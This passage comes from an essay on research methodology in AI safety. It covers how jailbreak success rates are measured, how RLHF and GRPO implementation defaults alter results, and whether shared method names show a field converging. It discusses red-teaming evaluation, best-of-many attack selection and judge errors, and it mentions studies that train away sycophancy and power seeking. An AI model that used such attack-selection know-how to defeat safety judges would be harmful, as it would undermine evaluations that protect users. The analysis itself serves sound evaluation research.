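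That selection makes the sample a poor guide to a judge's accuracy on ordinary responses, but it resembles an attacker making many attempts. An attack that keeps the most harmful-looking of many responses will tend to select the judge's mistakes. The formula for repeated attempts also applies to false positives. JADES had a false positive rate of 5.8% on the first of Mu's datasets. If its errors were independent, 50 harmless responses to a request would contain at least one false positive with probability 1 − 0.942⁵⁰, or about 95%. A model that never gave a harmful response could then appear to fail on almost every goal. The real figure would probably be lower, since a judge that correctly rejects one refusal will usually reject the next. Still, a judge that is accurate enough for single responses may not be accurate enough for the best of 50, so researchers need to validate the whole procedure,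 including the selection of responses.

Some disagreements between judges come from different success criteria rather than errors. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues interviewed practitioners who were unsure whether an attack succeeds when the model answers a dangerous request with instructions that would not work. The labellers for *A Coin Flip for Safety* could count such a response as harmful because they assessed willingness to comply, not technical accuracy. Nguyen and colleagues used a rubric that scores how specific and convincing a response is. A study of whether safety training makes models refuse could reasonably measure willingness to comply. A study of how much a model helps an attacker needs something closer to Nguyen and colleagues' rubric, and probably an expert to check whether the instructions would work.

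### Requests that are not harmful

The list of requests can also fail to represent the goals researchers have in mind. Chu and colleagues based their 160 requests on the usage policies of companies such as OpenAI and Google. Without any jailbreak, models complied with 31% to 52% of them, and with 80% to 94% in some categories. These rates are less alarming given what the requests ask for. One in the adult content category, for example, asks how the paid subscriptions of adult websites work, which no reasonable reading of the policies forbids.

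Chouldechova and colleagues examined the ten requests about political activities and found that complying with one would clearly violate OpenAI's policy, seven were borderline, and two were clearly acceptable. Several asked whether the model could do something, so a simple "yes" might count as a successful attack. Chu and colleagues had reported success rates above 0.80 in this category for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and had presented this as a failure to enforce the policy. The rate may accurately measure how often the models answered these ten requests, but it is weak evidence of how often they break the rules on political campaigning.

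Differences in attack success rate between categories are hard to interpret because the requests in each category may differ in severity. If the requests about adult content are mild and those about violence are extreme, attacks on a model can succeed more often for adult content without the model being less safe in that area. A comparison would make sense if both sets were representative samples of what users ask.

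### When comparable numbers are unnecessary

These requirements may be too strict for red-teaming, which exists to find problems rather than produce statistics. Chouldechova and colleagues accept this for exercises that serve as existence proofs. If a red-teamer gets a model to reveal private data from its training set, that one result proves the failure is possible, whether it took one attempt or 392 and whether or not anyone else would have chosen the same goal. Requiring a fixed list of requests could make the exercise worse, since its purpose is to find failures that nobody thought to list.

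The appropriate number of attempts can also depend on which risk a developer wants to measure. A developer worried about a determined attacker with unlimited access should check whether any of several hundred responses is harmful. If the concern is that users will receive harmful answers by accident, the developer should look at single responses to ordinary requests. Both results can be reported as attack success rates, as long as they aren't treated as measurements of the same risk.

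A red-teaming exercise can show that a failure exists, but the number of failures it finds does not by itself show how common failures are or whether they have become rarer. Suppose red-teamers find 40 failures in one version of a model and 12 in the next. The second version may be safer, or the second team may have had less time, narrower instructions or a stricter definition of failure. The developer can fix the 12 failures without knowing which explanation is right, but to say that the new version is safer, it would need two exercises with comparable goals, conditions and success criteria.

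## How software defaults shape RLHF

A red-teamer has to decide how many attempts to make, but a developer who trains a model with RLHF can leave dozens of comparable decisions to a software library's defaults without looking at them.

### The pipeline and its choices

In 2020, OpenAI researchers used human preferences to train models that summarise Reddit posts. Shengyi Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024), in *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, rebuilt that project from scratch and listed over 20 details that matter for reproducing it. They traced several of these in OpenAI's code. In one case, the code and the published paper gave different formulas for the random starting weights of the reward model's last layer.

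The pipeline has three steps:

1. Supervised fine-tuning: developers train a language model to imitate answers that people wrote.
2. Reward modelling: developers train the reward model to give the answer that people preferred a higher score, r.
3. Policy optimisation: an algorithm such as PPO (proximal policy optimisation) adjusts the first model, now called the policy, to increase

R = r − β × KL

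The KL divergence here is between the policy and the supervised model, and β sets the size of the penalty. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2026) describes the same steps and notes that popular open-source tools vary widely in how they implement them.

The first choice is which token training software uses to pad short answers to a common length. Developers often reuse the end-of-text token. Because the software ignores padding during training, the model then never learns to end its answers. Huang and colleagues advise using a separate padding token.

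In the second step, the reward model learns only from differences:

loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

where σ converts a number into a probability. Adding 5 to every score leaves the loss unchanged, so the scores have no natural zero. Huang and colleagues shifted them so that human-written summaries scored 0 on average.

The zero point matters for truncated answers, which reach the length limit without an end token. The reward model learns to score an answer only at its end token, so it has no meaningful score for these. Huang and colleagues gave each of them a score of −1, which is a penalty only if finished answers tend to score higher. In one of their examples, a finished summary from the supervised model scored −3.4, so it would have scored higher under this rule if it had been truncated.

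PPO also needs a value network, which predicts the eventual reward at each token. The difference between the actual and predicted reward, called the advantage, determines whether the policy becomes more or less likely to write that token again. Lambert lists three starting points for the value network: the reward model, the supervised model with a new output layer, and a fully re-initialised language model. The choice can greatly affect performance. Huang and colleagues started from the reward model, which gives the policy better updates early in training.

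Reward whitening is an optional step that rescales the rewards in each batch to a variance of 1. Huang and colleagues trained models with and without it, and the models trained with whitening wrote shorter summaries, which a GPT-3.5 judge preferred less often.

Runs that differed only in their random seed did not always produce similar models. Huang and colleagues trained each model size with four seeds. Two of the runs with 1 billion parameters moved very far from the supervised model and had a higher R than the others, but the judge preferred their summaries to human-written ones less than 20% of the time. Their best model, with 6.9 billion parameters, won nearly 80% of such comparisons.

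### Estimating and placing the KL penalty

An exact KL divergence would require averaging over every possible answer, so software estimates it from the answers that the policy writes. For a token with probability p under the policy and q under the supervised model, two common estimators are

k₁ = log(p/q)

k₃ = q/p − 1 − log(q/p)

Suppose only two tokens are possible. The policy gives each a probability of 0.5, while the supervised model gives them 0.25 and 0.75. The first estimator, k₁, is 0.69 for one token and −0.41 for the other, and the second is 0.19 and 0.09. Both average 0.14, the true KL divergence, but k₁ varies much more from token to token and turns the penalty into a bonus when it is negative.

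PPO implementations usually subtract the KL penalty from the reward, whereas GRPO, a newer algorithm, adds it to the loss, the quantity that training minimises. The same penalty coefficient β can then have different effects. For example, if the software divides all advantages by 4 to rescale them, a penalty in the reward shrinks along with the reward, but a penalty in the loss stays the same size and so becomes four times as strong relative to the reward.

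The estimator and the placement also interact. If software puts k₁ in the loss and differentiates it directly, each sampled token contributes the gradient of log p. Averaged over tokens that the policy itself writes, this is

Σ p × (∇p / p) = ∇ Σ p = ∇1 = 0

so the penalty has no effect on average. The same estimator works when it is part of the reward. A methods section that reports only "a KL penalty with β = 0.05" therefore does not specify what the penalty does.

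Some studies that use the name RLHF don't use PPO. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (2025) compares RLHF with DPO (direct preference optimisation), a simpler alternative. For the RLHF side, the paper replaces PPO with a regression on pairs of answers to make training more stable. The regression penalises the squared difference between the gap in the two answers' rewards and the gap in the rewards implied by the policy. This may be a reasonable substitute, but results obtained with it do not necessarily apply to PPO.

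### GRPO and two ways to average a loss

GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), which DeepSeek introduced in 2024, removes the value network. The policy writes a group of answers to each question, and every token in answer i gets the same advantage:

Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

If all the answers in a group receive the same reward, every advantage is 0, so the group contributes nothing to learning from the reward.

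Like PPO, GRPO calculates a loss for each token from its advantage and from the ratio of its current probability to its probability when the policy wrote the answer. The algorithm clips this ratio, typically to between 0.8 and 1.2, to limit each update. The software then has to combine the token losses ℓᵢₜ into one number. With B answers, where answer i has nᵢ tokens, standard GRPO averages within each answer first:

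L = (1/B) Σᵢ (1/nᵢ) Σₜ ℓᵢₜ

The alternative, which the 2025 method DAPO uses, averages over all tokens at once:

L = (Σᵢ Σₜ ℓᵢₜ) / (Σᵢ nᵢ)

Suppose a batch has one answer of 100 tokens and another of 400.

| | Average within answers first | Average over all tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Weight of each token in the short answer | 1/2 × 1/100 = 0.005 | 1/500 = 0.002 |
| Weight of each token in the long answer | 1/2 × 1/400 = 0.00125 | 1/500 = 0.002 |
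| Total weight of the short answer | 50% | 20% |
| Total weight of the long answer | 50% | 80% |

Under the first rule, a token in the short answer counts four times as much as one in the long answer. Under the second, all tokens count equally, so the long answer has four times the total influence. Both rules are defensible, depending on whether the answer or the token is the unit of interest.

Two teams could select the same averaging option and get different weights because one had less memory. When memory is short, developers split a batch into smaller parts and add up the gradients, which Lambert warns can change the balance between short and long answers. In the example, if the software processes each answer separately and averages over the tokens in each part, the weights become proportional to 1/100 and 1/400, as under the first rule.

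Most of the evidence on these choices comes from experiments on math problems. GRPO can be used with a learned reward model, but developers also widely use it with rewards that a program assigns by checking the answer, such as 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Training with these rewards isn't RLHF, because they don't come from human preferences. The arithmetic of averaging is the same in both cases, but a learned reward can be wrong in ways that an answer key can't, and it often takes many values instead of two. Experiments on math problems can therefore show that a choice can change the results, but not how much it would change them in RLHF.

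### What the Dr. GRPO experiments found

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* that GRPO has two biases, one of which comes from dividing each answer's loss by its length. Among correct answers, this favours short ones, because each token is reinforced more strongly, while among wrong answers it favours long ones, because the penalty is spread over more tokens.

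The second bias comes from dividing by the standard deviation. Suppose the policy writes eight answers to each of two questions, getting one right on the hard question and four right on the medium one. Without the division, a correct answer's advantage is 0.875 on the hard question and 0.5 on the medium one. With it, the advantages are 2.65 and 1, so the hard question gains relative weight. Very easy questions also gain relative weight.

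Some details of this calculation make little difference. PyTorch's standard deviation function divides by n − 1 by default, rather than n. For groups of eight, this makes every advantage about 6.5% smaller but doesn't change the relative weight of different questions.

Dr. GRPO (short for "GRPO Done Right"), a variant by Liu and colleagues, removes the division by the standard deviation and divides by a constant instead of the answer length. Liu and colleagues trained the 1.5-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-1.5B on mathematics problems with each version. Answers grew longer under both as the reward rose, but under GRPO they kept growing after the improvement in reward had slowed. Dr. GRPO produced much shorter wrong answers. They claim that it uses tokens more efficiently while maintaining reasoning performance, not that it improves reasoning.

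The compared models were trained separately, so differences between them can come from chance as well as from the loss. The length result is still fairly convincing because it goes in the direction that the derivation predicts, and a comparison on a 3-billion-parameter Llama model showed a similar pattern. However, Dr. GRPO makes two changes at once, and the evidence doesn't establish how much each contributed.

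Liu and colleagues also report 43.3% on AIME 2024, or 13 of 30 problems. That result comes from a complete recipe with a larger base model, a particular prompt template and selected training questions, so it doesn't measure the benefit of changing the loss alone.

The template alone can change how much training appears to help. Before reinforcement learning, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B averaged 7.9% on five mathematics benchmarks with one template, 24.2% with another and 33.1% with none. After training on suitable questions, all three versions reached about 40%. The apparent gain from reinforcement learning was therefore about 32 points with the first template and about 7 with no template.

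Switching to the corrected loss does not always change a study's conclusion. *Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models* (2025) examines what models learn from correct answers alone and from wrong answers alone. The length bias pushes these two cases in opposite directions, so it could have produced the difference between them. Repeating the experiment with Liu and colleagues' correction showed the same performance trends.

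### A small test of four variants

In *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs*, Hou (2026) changed the GRPO calculation in stages while keeping the rest of the training the same. The first variant replaced the answer length with a constant. The second, Dr. GRPO, also removed the division by the standard deviation. The third reinforced only above-average answers, and the fourth divided by the mean reward instead of the standard deviation. Hou trained a 1-billion-parameter model on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, for 80 steps with two random seeds per variant.

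The variants' average accuracies ranged from 0.497 to 0.537, a spread of 0.040. Dr. GRPO scored 0.529 and 0.544 with its two seeds, compared with 0.526 for a single run of standard GRPO. Hou concludes that the differences are within seed noise, but the two seeds of any one variant differed by at most 0.018, less than half the spread between variants. Two seeds per variant are too few to rank the variants or to show that they are equivalent.

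The result makes a very large effect on accuracy unlikely in this setting. It is weaker evidence about long reasoning, where answer length can vary much more. In Hou's standard run, the average answer grew only from about 107 tokens to between 126 and 136. The result is also compatible with that of Liu and colleagues, whose main claim is about length.

Other choices in the same study had far larger effects. The untrained model solved 0.08% of the problems when the prompt contained no examples and 18.27% when it contained three. Without examples, all eight answers in a group would be wrong for about 99.4% of questions (0.9992⁸), leaving GRPO almost nothing to learn from. At the start of one run, accuracy was also much higher when the software always chose the most probable token (0.423) than when it sampled tokens according to their probabilities (0.214).

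The effect of clipping depends on the number of updates per batch. If the software makes one update per batch, the probability ratio is 1 at that update, so clipping does nothing. Hou then made 32 updates from each batch, so the later ones used answers from an outdated policy. Two methods with clipping scored between 0.521 and 0.538, about the same as the standard run, while two without it scored between 0.463 and 0.491.

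### Five PPO programs that were not interchangeable

Researchers often treat different implementations of the same algorithm as interchangeable. *On the Mistaken Assumption of Interchangeable Deep Reinforcement Learning Implementations* (Hundal, Xiao et al., 2025) found 23 papers that make this assumption and tested it on five PPO implementations. The study gave all five the same hyperparameters and used each to train five agents on 56 Atari games.

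Agents trained with three of the implementations (Stable Baselines3, CleanRL and OpenAI's original Baselines) scored better than a professional human tester in 50% of trials, compared with less than 15% for the other two, RLlib and Tianshou. Hundal and colleagues suspect critical bugs in the latter two implementations.

The three better implementations performed about equally well overall, but their scores differed significantly in nine games. The researchers traced three of these differences to a default in the separate library that runs the games. The library Baselines used allowed longer episodes before restarting the game. The last column below shows Baselines' average scores after the researchers gave it the same limit as the other two.

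| Game | Stable Baselines3 | CleanRL | Baselines | Baselines, same limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atlantis | 881,192 | 946,388 | 2,088,141 | 848,218 |
| Double Dunk | −2.7 | −3.4 | −13.4 | −3.0 |
| Tennis | −4.2 | −4.2 | −14.2 | −3.9 |

The longer limit more than doubled the score in Atlantis but lowered it in the other two games. Two other differences, in how the programs clipped and averaged gradients, explained none of the discrepancies. Results in six games still differed for unknown reasons.

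Hundal and colleagues also repeated part of an influential study of another algorithm, DDPG, with a different implementation. The original study had recommended a particular network size, reward scale and batch size. Only the batch size recommendation held up. The recommended network size was no better than one of the alternatives, and the reward scale made no clear difference.

These percentages can't be carried over to RLHF, because an Atari agent learns a game from scratch, whereas an RLHF policy starts as a capable language model and usually stays close to it. But RLHF software also limits episode length, by setting a maximum number of tokens in an answer, and a researcher can overlook that limit just as easily.

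### Defaults in the training frameworks

Most developers don't write their own training code. *From RL Papers to Framework Code* (Pan, 2026) studies seven open-source frameworks for training language models with reinforcement learning: TRL, verl, OpenRLHF, NeMo-RL, ROLL, slime and AReaL. Pan's software reads the parts of the code that define each framework's algorithms, at every change to the main version. It matches each option name to one of 65 methods and stops with an error if it finds a name that nobody has assigned to a method. Pan also records whether each method is on by default, is turned on automatically by another feature, or has to be selected.

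Of 1,598 papers from January 2025 to June 2026 that proposed a general training method, 37 had a method implemented in at least one framework by October 2026. Very few of these methods became defaults. TRL made averaging the loss over all tokens the default in August 2025. A study from July 2025 and another from September 2025 could therefore both report "GRPO in TRL with default settings" but have used different losses.

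In March 2025, Liu and colleagues found that TRL, verl and OpenRLHF all divided the PPO loss by the length of the answer, although the published PPO objective does not. This practice was older than GRPO. Researchers who chose PPO over GRPO could therefore train with the same length bias as GRPO without knowing it. By October 2026, all three frameworks offered options for changing GRPO's calculations.

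| Method | TRL | verl | OpenRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging over all tokens | `dapo` (default) | `recipe/dapo` | None listed |
| Dr. GRPO | `dr_grpo`, `scale_rewards` | `norm_adv_by_std_in_grpo`, `seq-mean-token-sum-norm` | `dr_grpo`, `no_std_norm` |
| GSPO (one probability ratio per answer) | `importance_sampling_level` | `gspo` | `gspo` |

TRL also sets the KL coefficient, β, to 0 by default. This makes sense for mathematics. Liu and colleagues explain that the KL penalty keeps the policy close to the kind of answers on which the reward model is accurate, and that this protection is unnecessary when an automatic checker scores the answers. In RLHF with a learned reward model, the same default removes a safeguard against answers that earn high scores without being good. Users can change the setting if they know it exists.

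Frameworks can also differ in how they handle a failed reward calculation. Masters and colleagues found that the library Verifiers records a crash in the reward function as a reward of 0, while TRL marks a missing reward as missing. In Verifiers, a software error can therefore make a good answer count as a failure.

### One method under seven names

The frameworks also give different names to the same method, which can lead readers to assume the methods differ (the jangle fallacy). One example is clip-higher, part of DAPO. Ordinary clipping limits the ratio of a token's new probability to its old one, using the same margin above and below 1. With a margin of 0.2, a token that starts at a probability of 0.01 gets no further encouragement above 0.012. Clip-higher uses a larger upper margin, such as 0.3, which raises the limit to 0.013 and makes it easier for the policy to learn unlikely but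 useful tokens.

All seven frameworks offer this method, and each uses a different option name.

| Framework | Option for clip-higher |
|---|---|
| verl | `clip_ratio_high` |
| TRL | `epsilon_high` |
| OpenRLHF | `eps_clip_low_high` |
| slime | `eps_clip_high` |
| NeMo-RL | `ratio_clip_max` |
| ROLL | `pg_clip_high` |
| AReaL | `eps_clip_higher` |

A search for any one of these names would find users of one framework and miss those of the other six. Someone who compared configuration files word by word would count this one setting as seven. Matching the options is only the first step in comparing the specifications, because the values could still differ.

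The same frameworks can also lead readers to mistake different methods for the same one. In TRL, the `dapo` setting selects only averaging over all tokens. In verl, the DAPO recipe combines that averaging with clip-higher, a filter that removes groups with identical rewards, and special treatment of overlong answers. Two papers that report using "DAPO" could therefore have only the averaging in common.

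The label "Dr. GRPO" has a similar problem. The method has two separate parts, and the options Pan lists for slime and ROLL each change a different one. The slime option turns off division by the standard deviation, while the ROLL option changes the normalisation by length. A table that marked both frameworks as supporting Dr. GRPO would be correct by Pan's mapping, but turning on the listed option would make a different change in each.

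Pan read 13 technical reports on large models and found that three describe variants of known methods under names of their own. For instance, DeepSeek's "Keep Routing" and a method that others call rollout routing replay both reuse in training the same parts of the network that were active when the model wrote the answer.

Pan's software initially found 28 of the 37 papers by matching option names. Pan found the other nine by searching the frameworks' files for citations and checking the code next to them. One of the methods found this way, a correction to the gradient of the KL penalty, has no option name. A NeMo-RL developer tried it in June 2025 and withdrew it because it brought no improvement. A year later, a bug fix made it part of every NeMo-RL run with a KL penalty, so users now apply the correction without having selected it.

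## What the number of papers naming a method can show

Counting method names would miss the NeMo-RL users who apply a correction they never selected, and would group together every paper that reports using "DAPO". Researchers have still counted the methods in AI safety papers, mostly to answer questions other than whether the field is converging.

### Three counts of methods

In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) reviewed 383 mostly peer-reviewed papers. They searched two databases on 1 November 2023 for papers that combined a term such as "machine learning" with a word beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align". They then added others by following citations from 11 influential works.

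Their categories are much broader than method names. The largest, applied algorithms, includes robust classifiers, adversarial attacks and ways to make a model forget data. Reinforcement learning with human feedback is one of several topics under agent simulations. Mechanistic interpretability, the study of a network's inner workings, is a single category. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh use the review to argue that AI safety covers much more than existential risk and should include people with other motivations. They don't claim that the field is converging on any method.

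Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh later extended their collection in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026), which covers 3,555 papers, 1,780 on AI safety and the rest on AI ethics. One of the two researchers read the titles and abstracts and gave each paper up to three detailed labels. Some of the labels for ways to reduce risk are close to the names of alignment methods.

| Method | Closest label | Papers |
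|---|---|---|
| RLHF | Fine-tuning with human or AI feedback | 78 |
| Steering vectors | Concept-based methods and steering | 69 |
| Activation patching | Circuit analysis | 66 |
| Red-teaming | Red-teaming for reliability (from the ethics list) | 14 |

The labels match the methods only loosely. Steering shares a label with other methods that work with a model's concepts. Activation patching has no label of its own, so a paper that uses it might appear under circuit analysis, under causal scrubbing (a related test, with 64 papers) or under neither. The safety list has no label for red-teaming. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh did not compare these labels with a second person's, so nobody knows how much another reader would have agreed.

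Each figure is a total for the whole collection, so it can't show a rise over time. Comparing the 2025 review with the 2026 study wouldn't help, because the 2026 study added preprints from 35 laboratories and individual researchers and used much finer categories. A method could appear more common in the 2026 study only because its users tend to publish preprints.

The main argument of the 2026 study is that safety and ethics researchers should work together on the problems they share. Its remark about convergence is tentative. The wording of safety papers has become more similar to that of ethics papers. This may be because their meaning is converging, or only because AI writing tools make papers sound alike.

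In a third study, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) do claim convergence, but only among their own AI agents. The agents, built on Claude Opus 4.8, worked as researchers on ten problems, such as sycophancy (agreeing with users when they are wrong) and power seeking. An agent would propose a training method, describe it in a short paper, train a small model for about 30 minutes and receive a score. The agents proposed 1,601 methods in total.

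On sycophancy, 98% of the methods used self-distillation, which here meant training the model on its own non-sycophantic answers. On power seeking, 95% used preference optimisation, which trains a model directly on pairs of better and worse answers. Across all ten problems, self-distillation accounted for only 14% of the methods and preference optimisation for 28%. A single count over the whole collection would therefore not have shown that nearly all the agents chose the same technique on some problems, or that the technique they chose differed between problems.

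Chen and colleagues call each problem a "method monoculture" and attribute the pattern to the dominant literature on each problem. The agents' choices were also far from independent, because they read the same survey of earlier work, saw the same leaderboard and could extend one another's code. For most problems, they favoured one method throughout, so its share was high but did not rise. On two problems, jailbreaks and concealed uncertainty, they switched from supervised fine-tuning to preference optimisation once it performed better.

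### From a shared name to a converging field

None of these studies argues that a common method name proves convergence in the field. A reader who wants to draw that conclusion needs four premises:

1. Many papers share a method name.
2. Papers that share a method name share a procedure.
3. Papers that share a procedure have comparable results.
4. If more and more papers have comparable results, the field is converging.

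The first premise fails when the person counting the papers assigns the label. A paper listed under "concept-based methods and steering" may never mention steering, and a paper that uses steering throughout may omit the word from its abstract.

The second premise is most likely to hold when researchers run the same version of the same software and don't change its settings. It failed for the seven patching studies, no two of which matched on all six axes. Two of Chen and colleagues' searches for ways to reduce sycophancy provide another example. In the first search, the agents could use any technique. In the second, they could combine supervised fine-tuning with self-distillation but could not use steering or several other techniques. The best method from each search used self-distillation. The first search's best method closed 26.4% of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect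 one, and the second's closed 18.7%.

Chen and colleagues attribute the difference chiefly to steering. Most methods in the unrestricted search used it, typically to make a less sycophantic copy that the model then learned to imitate. The team ran each search only once, so chance may explain part of the difference. But a count of training methods would list both winners as "self-distillation" and omit steering, which probably distinguished them.

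Readers often can't check whether two papers share a procedure, because the papers don't disclose enough. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, reports a pilot audit of ten alignment papers on five yes-or-no markers of good practice. One paper met the transparency marker, and one met the complete reporting marker. These figures are rough because the audit had only ten papers and one coder. The 95% interval for each runs from 1.8% to 40.4%.

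Navaie also scored eight influential papers from 0 to 2 on each of eight principles. The four papers on RLHF and related methods averaged 0.75 for transparency and 0 for full reporting, which covers failed experiments, funding and conflicts of interest. The eight papers include some from which other researchers learned RLHF, but they are not a representative sample.

The third premise can fail even when the procedure is nearly identical. Chen and colleagues had agents spend a week improving a model with 32 billion parameters and another week improving one with 72 billion. They audited both models with the same simulated conversations and scored them with the same formula. The best score was 21.61 for the smaller model and 38.66 for the larger one. They warn against comparing these scores directly, because each measures improvement over that model's own starting point and the models come from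 different families.

Results can also be comparable without a shared procedure, as with the toxic speech tests in English and French. The third premise therefore describes only one way for a field to get comparable results.

The fourth premise omits whether the results agree. Comparable studies may contradict one another, and better comparability would then make the disagreement easier to see without resolving it.

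A method's share of papers may grow without researchers in any subfield becoming more likely to use it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20 of 100 alignment papers are about interpretability and half of those use activation patching. Patching then appears in 10% of all papers. Some years later, 60 of 100 papers are about interpretability and half of those still use patching, so it appears in 30%. Its share has tripled only because interpretability has grown. Counting papers within each subfield would show this.

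Results that agree could also share an error that nobody has looked for. None of the ten papers in Navaie's pilot cited an independent replication, a third-party audit or an external red-teaming study of its central claim. The interval for this figure reaches 27.8%, so a sizeable minority of papers may have such checks, but most probably do not.

Alignment researchers may be converging even though the premise is false. For example, they may be reaching the same conclusions by different procedures, which a count of names can't show.

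### An invented sample of 100 papers

The gap between sharing a name and sharing a specification is easy to underestimate. The following numbers are invented. Suppose that 60 of 100 papers name activation patching, and that the other 40 use unrelated methods. The sample contains 4,950 pairs of papers:

100 × 99 / 2 = 4,950

Of these, 1,770 pairs share the name:

60 × 59 / 2 = 1,770, or 36% of all pairs

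Now suppose that the 60 papers split evenly over ten specifications, with six papers each. Each group of six contains 15 pairs, so the number of pairs that share a specification is

10 × (6 × 5 / 2) = 150, or 3% of all pairs

Even among the 60 patching papers, two chosen at random would match only 8.5% of the time (150 of 1,770 pairs).

The result depends on how many specifications there are and how evenly the papers split among them. It also changes if researchers use several names for one procedure.

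| The 60 papers | Pairs that share a name | Pairs that share a specification |
|---|---|---|
| One name, one specification | 36% | 36% |
| One name, ten specifications with 6 papers each | 36% | 3% |
| One name, one specification with 33 papers and nine with 3 each | 36% | 11% |
| Four names with 15 papers each, one specification | 8% | 36% |

In the first three rows, a count of papers naming activation patching would give 60, although specification agreement varies by a factor of twelve. In the last row, the count would be only 15, although all 60 papers follow the same procedure.

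Both problems occur together in real papers. "Activation patching" covers many specifications and, like clip-higher, also has several other names. If every procedure had only one name, the share of pairs with a common name would set an upper limit on the share with a common specification. When procedures have several names, a count gives neither an upper nor a lower limit.

Merging synonyms before counting would correct the last row of the table, but an annotator can also merge methods that differ. Chen and colleagues group three preference optimisation algorithms, DPO, IPO and ORPO, which have different loss functions. This makes sense for a study of broad families of methods, but it would hide relevant differences in a study of whether researchers train models in the same way.

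### What a shared name can mark

A defender of counting could reply that requiring identical specifications is too strict. Scientists often work on the same problems, learn from the same examples and use the same tools while differing in the details, and a shared method name may be the easiest sign of this to find. Historians and sociologists of science have described several ways this happens.

In a 1969 postscript to *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), the philosopher of science Thomas Kuhn separated two meanings of "paradigm". The broad meaning covers all the beliefs, values and techniques that a scientific community shares. The narrow meaning is an exemplar, a concrete solution to one problem that scientists use as a model for solving others. Scientists who have learned from the same exemplar can recognise good work without having agreed on explicit rules.

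The IOI circuit in GPT-2 small arguably plays this role in interpretability. Zhang and Nanda, Miller and colleagues, and Vaidyanathan and colleagues all returned to this task with different settings, and sharing an example let them show how much those settings matter. If each had studied a different behaviour in a different model, nobody could have said whether their results disagreed because of the settings or because of what they studied.

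The self-distillation methods for sycophancy that Chen and colleagues counted built on a 2023 technique by Wei and colleagues that trains models on synthetic data. The 98% figure is therefore good evidence that the agents drew on common earlier work, but it doesn't establish that they followed one procedure.

The number of papers naming a method is weaker evidence that the method was the best one. In another experiment, Chen and colleagues accepted only methods that a language model judged sufficiently novel. On power seeking, the winning method did much better than the usual one in simulated conversations, but on sycophancy it did worse. A popular example can help researchers find a good method quickly but also keep them from finding a better one.

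People who use the same word may also have learned it from different examples. Kuhn tells of an investigator who asked a chemist and a physicist whether a single helium atom is a molecule. The chemist said it is, because it behaves like one in the kinetic theory of gases, and the physicist said it isn't, because it has no molecular spectrum. A count of scientists who use the word "molecule" would include both.

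A different defence starts from cooperation between people who disagree. Star and Griesemer (1989), in *Institutional Ecology, 'Translations' and Boundary Objects*, studied the early decades of the Museum of Vertebrate Zoology in Berkeley. Its collections depended on professional biologists, amateur naturalists, a wealthy patron and university administrators, who had different aims and attached different meanings to the same specimens. Star and Griesemer concluded that "consensus is not necessary for cooperation".

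They explained part of the museum's success by what they called boundary objects, which several groups can adapt to their own needs but all still recognise. For example, all the groups were interested in species, habitats and the terrain of California. Each group could define such an object loosely when dealing with the others and precisely in its own work. "Red-teaming" might work in a similar way, since it gives security specialists and social scientists a common topic while each group keeps its own definition of a successful attack.

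But boundary objects were only half of the explanation, and standardised methods were the other half. Joseph Grinnell, the museum's first director, wrote precise rules for collecting, describing and preserving specimens, so that many different people could contribute to one body of research. Star and Griesemer explicitly reject the idea that tolerating differences would have been enough. Their case supports the value of a loosely defined common term, but it also suggests that researchers need standard procedures to pool their data.

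Star later objected that much of the work on boundary objects had concentrated on how people can interpret the same object differently. The original idea also included what the groups need for their work and how they move between loose common uses of the object and precise local ones. By that standard, differing definitions of red-teaming aren't enough to make it a boundary object. A dataset of attack prompts that several groups exchange and adapt would be a better candidate than the name.

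Groups can also use the same tool without engaging much with each other's work. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found autoencoders in both of their collections, where ethics researchers used them to study bias in a model's representations and safety researchers used them to find interpretable concepts. Yet when a language model classified papers by how far they engaged with the other field and combined its ideas with their own, it labeled 95.4% as disengaged.

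Some techniques spread with more of their procedure specified than a name alone can specify. *The Molecular Biological Bandwagon in Cancer Research* (Fujimura, 1988) examines how a new approach spread through cancer laboratories. The approach combined a theory about oncogenes, genes that can cause cancer, with techniques for recombining DNA. Fujimura calls this combination a "standardized" package and argues that the approach grew quickly with the help of the package, which many laboratories and lines of research could adopt.

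A training library such as TRL is perhaps the closest equivalent in alignment. Two teams that install the same release and keep its defaults share much of a specification, even if their papers report only "GRPO". Teams that use different releases may share less, because defaults can change, as TRL's did. A package that is easy to adopt can also spread quickly whether or not its results are right, so rapid growth in users is poor evidence that they agree on conclusions.

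A little evidence suggests that names can predict practice in alignment research. In Navaie's pilot, all four papers on red-teaming, safety evaluation or robustness reported worst-case or adversarial results, and none of the six papers on RLHF or mechanistic interpretability did. This is partly because red-teaming and robustness research consists largely of adversarial testing. Still, a reader who knew only a paper's area could have guessed correctly whether it included such results.

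If the share of interpretability papers that name activation patching rises, more researchers are probably asking related questions, learning from the same examples and using the same tools. This nominal convergence is a real change in the field, and it can make later disagreements easier to find and test. Researchers who share an example may still specify the method differently and reach different conclusions. Stronger evidence of even this modest convergence could come from recording which papers reuse the same worked example, dataset or software release, instead of relying on the name alone.

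## Measuring agreement between procedures

Measuring specification agreement requires recording each study's settings and comparing them, because two papers that share a worked example or a software release may still use different settings.

### From papers to a table of choices

A team that wanted to measure agreement among activation patching studies could proceed as follows:

1. Define the population, such as all papers from one year that report activation patching, and draw a random sample.
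2. Write a codebook that lists the axes and the allowed values for each, before reading the sample.
3. Code every study from both the paper and its software. If they conflict, follow the software, because it produced the results.
4. Have a second person code the same studies independently, and check how often the two coders agree.
5. Mark a choice as missing if neither the paper nor the software reveals it, and as not applicable if the researchers never faced it.
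6. Calculate agreement over all pairs of studies.
7. Report the lowest and highest agreement that the missing entries would allow.

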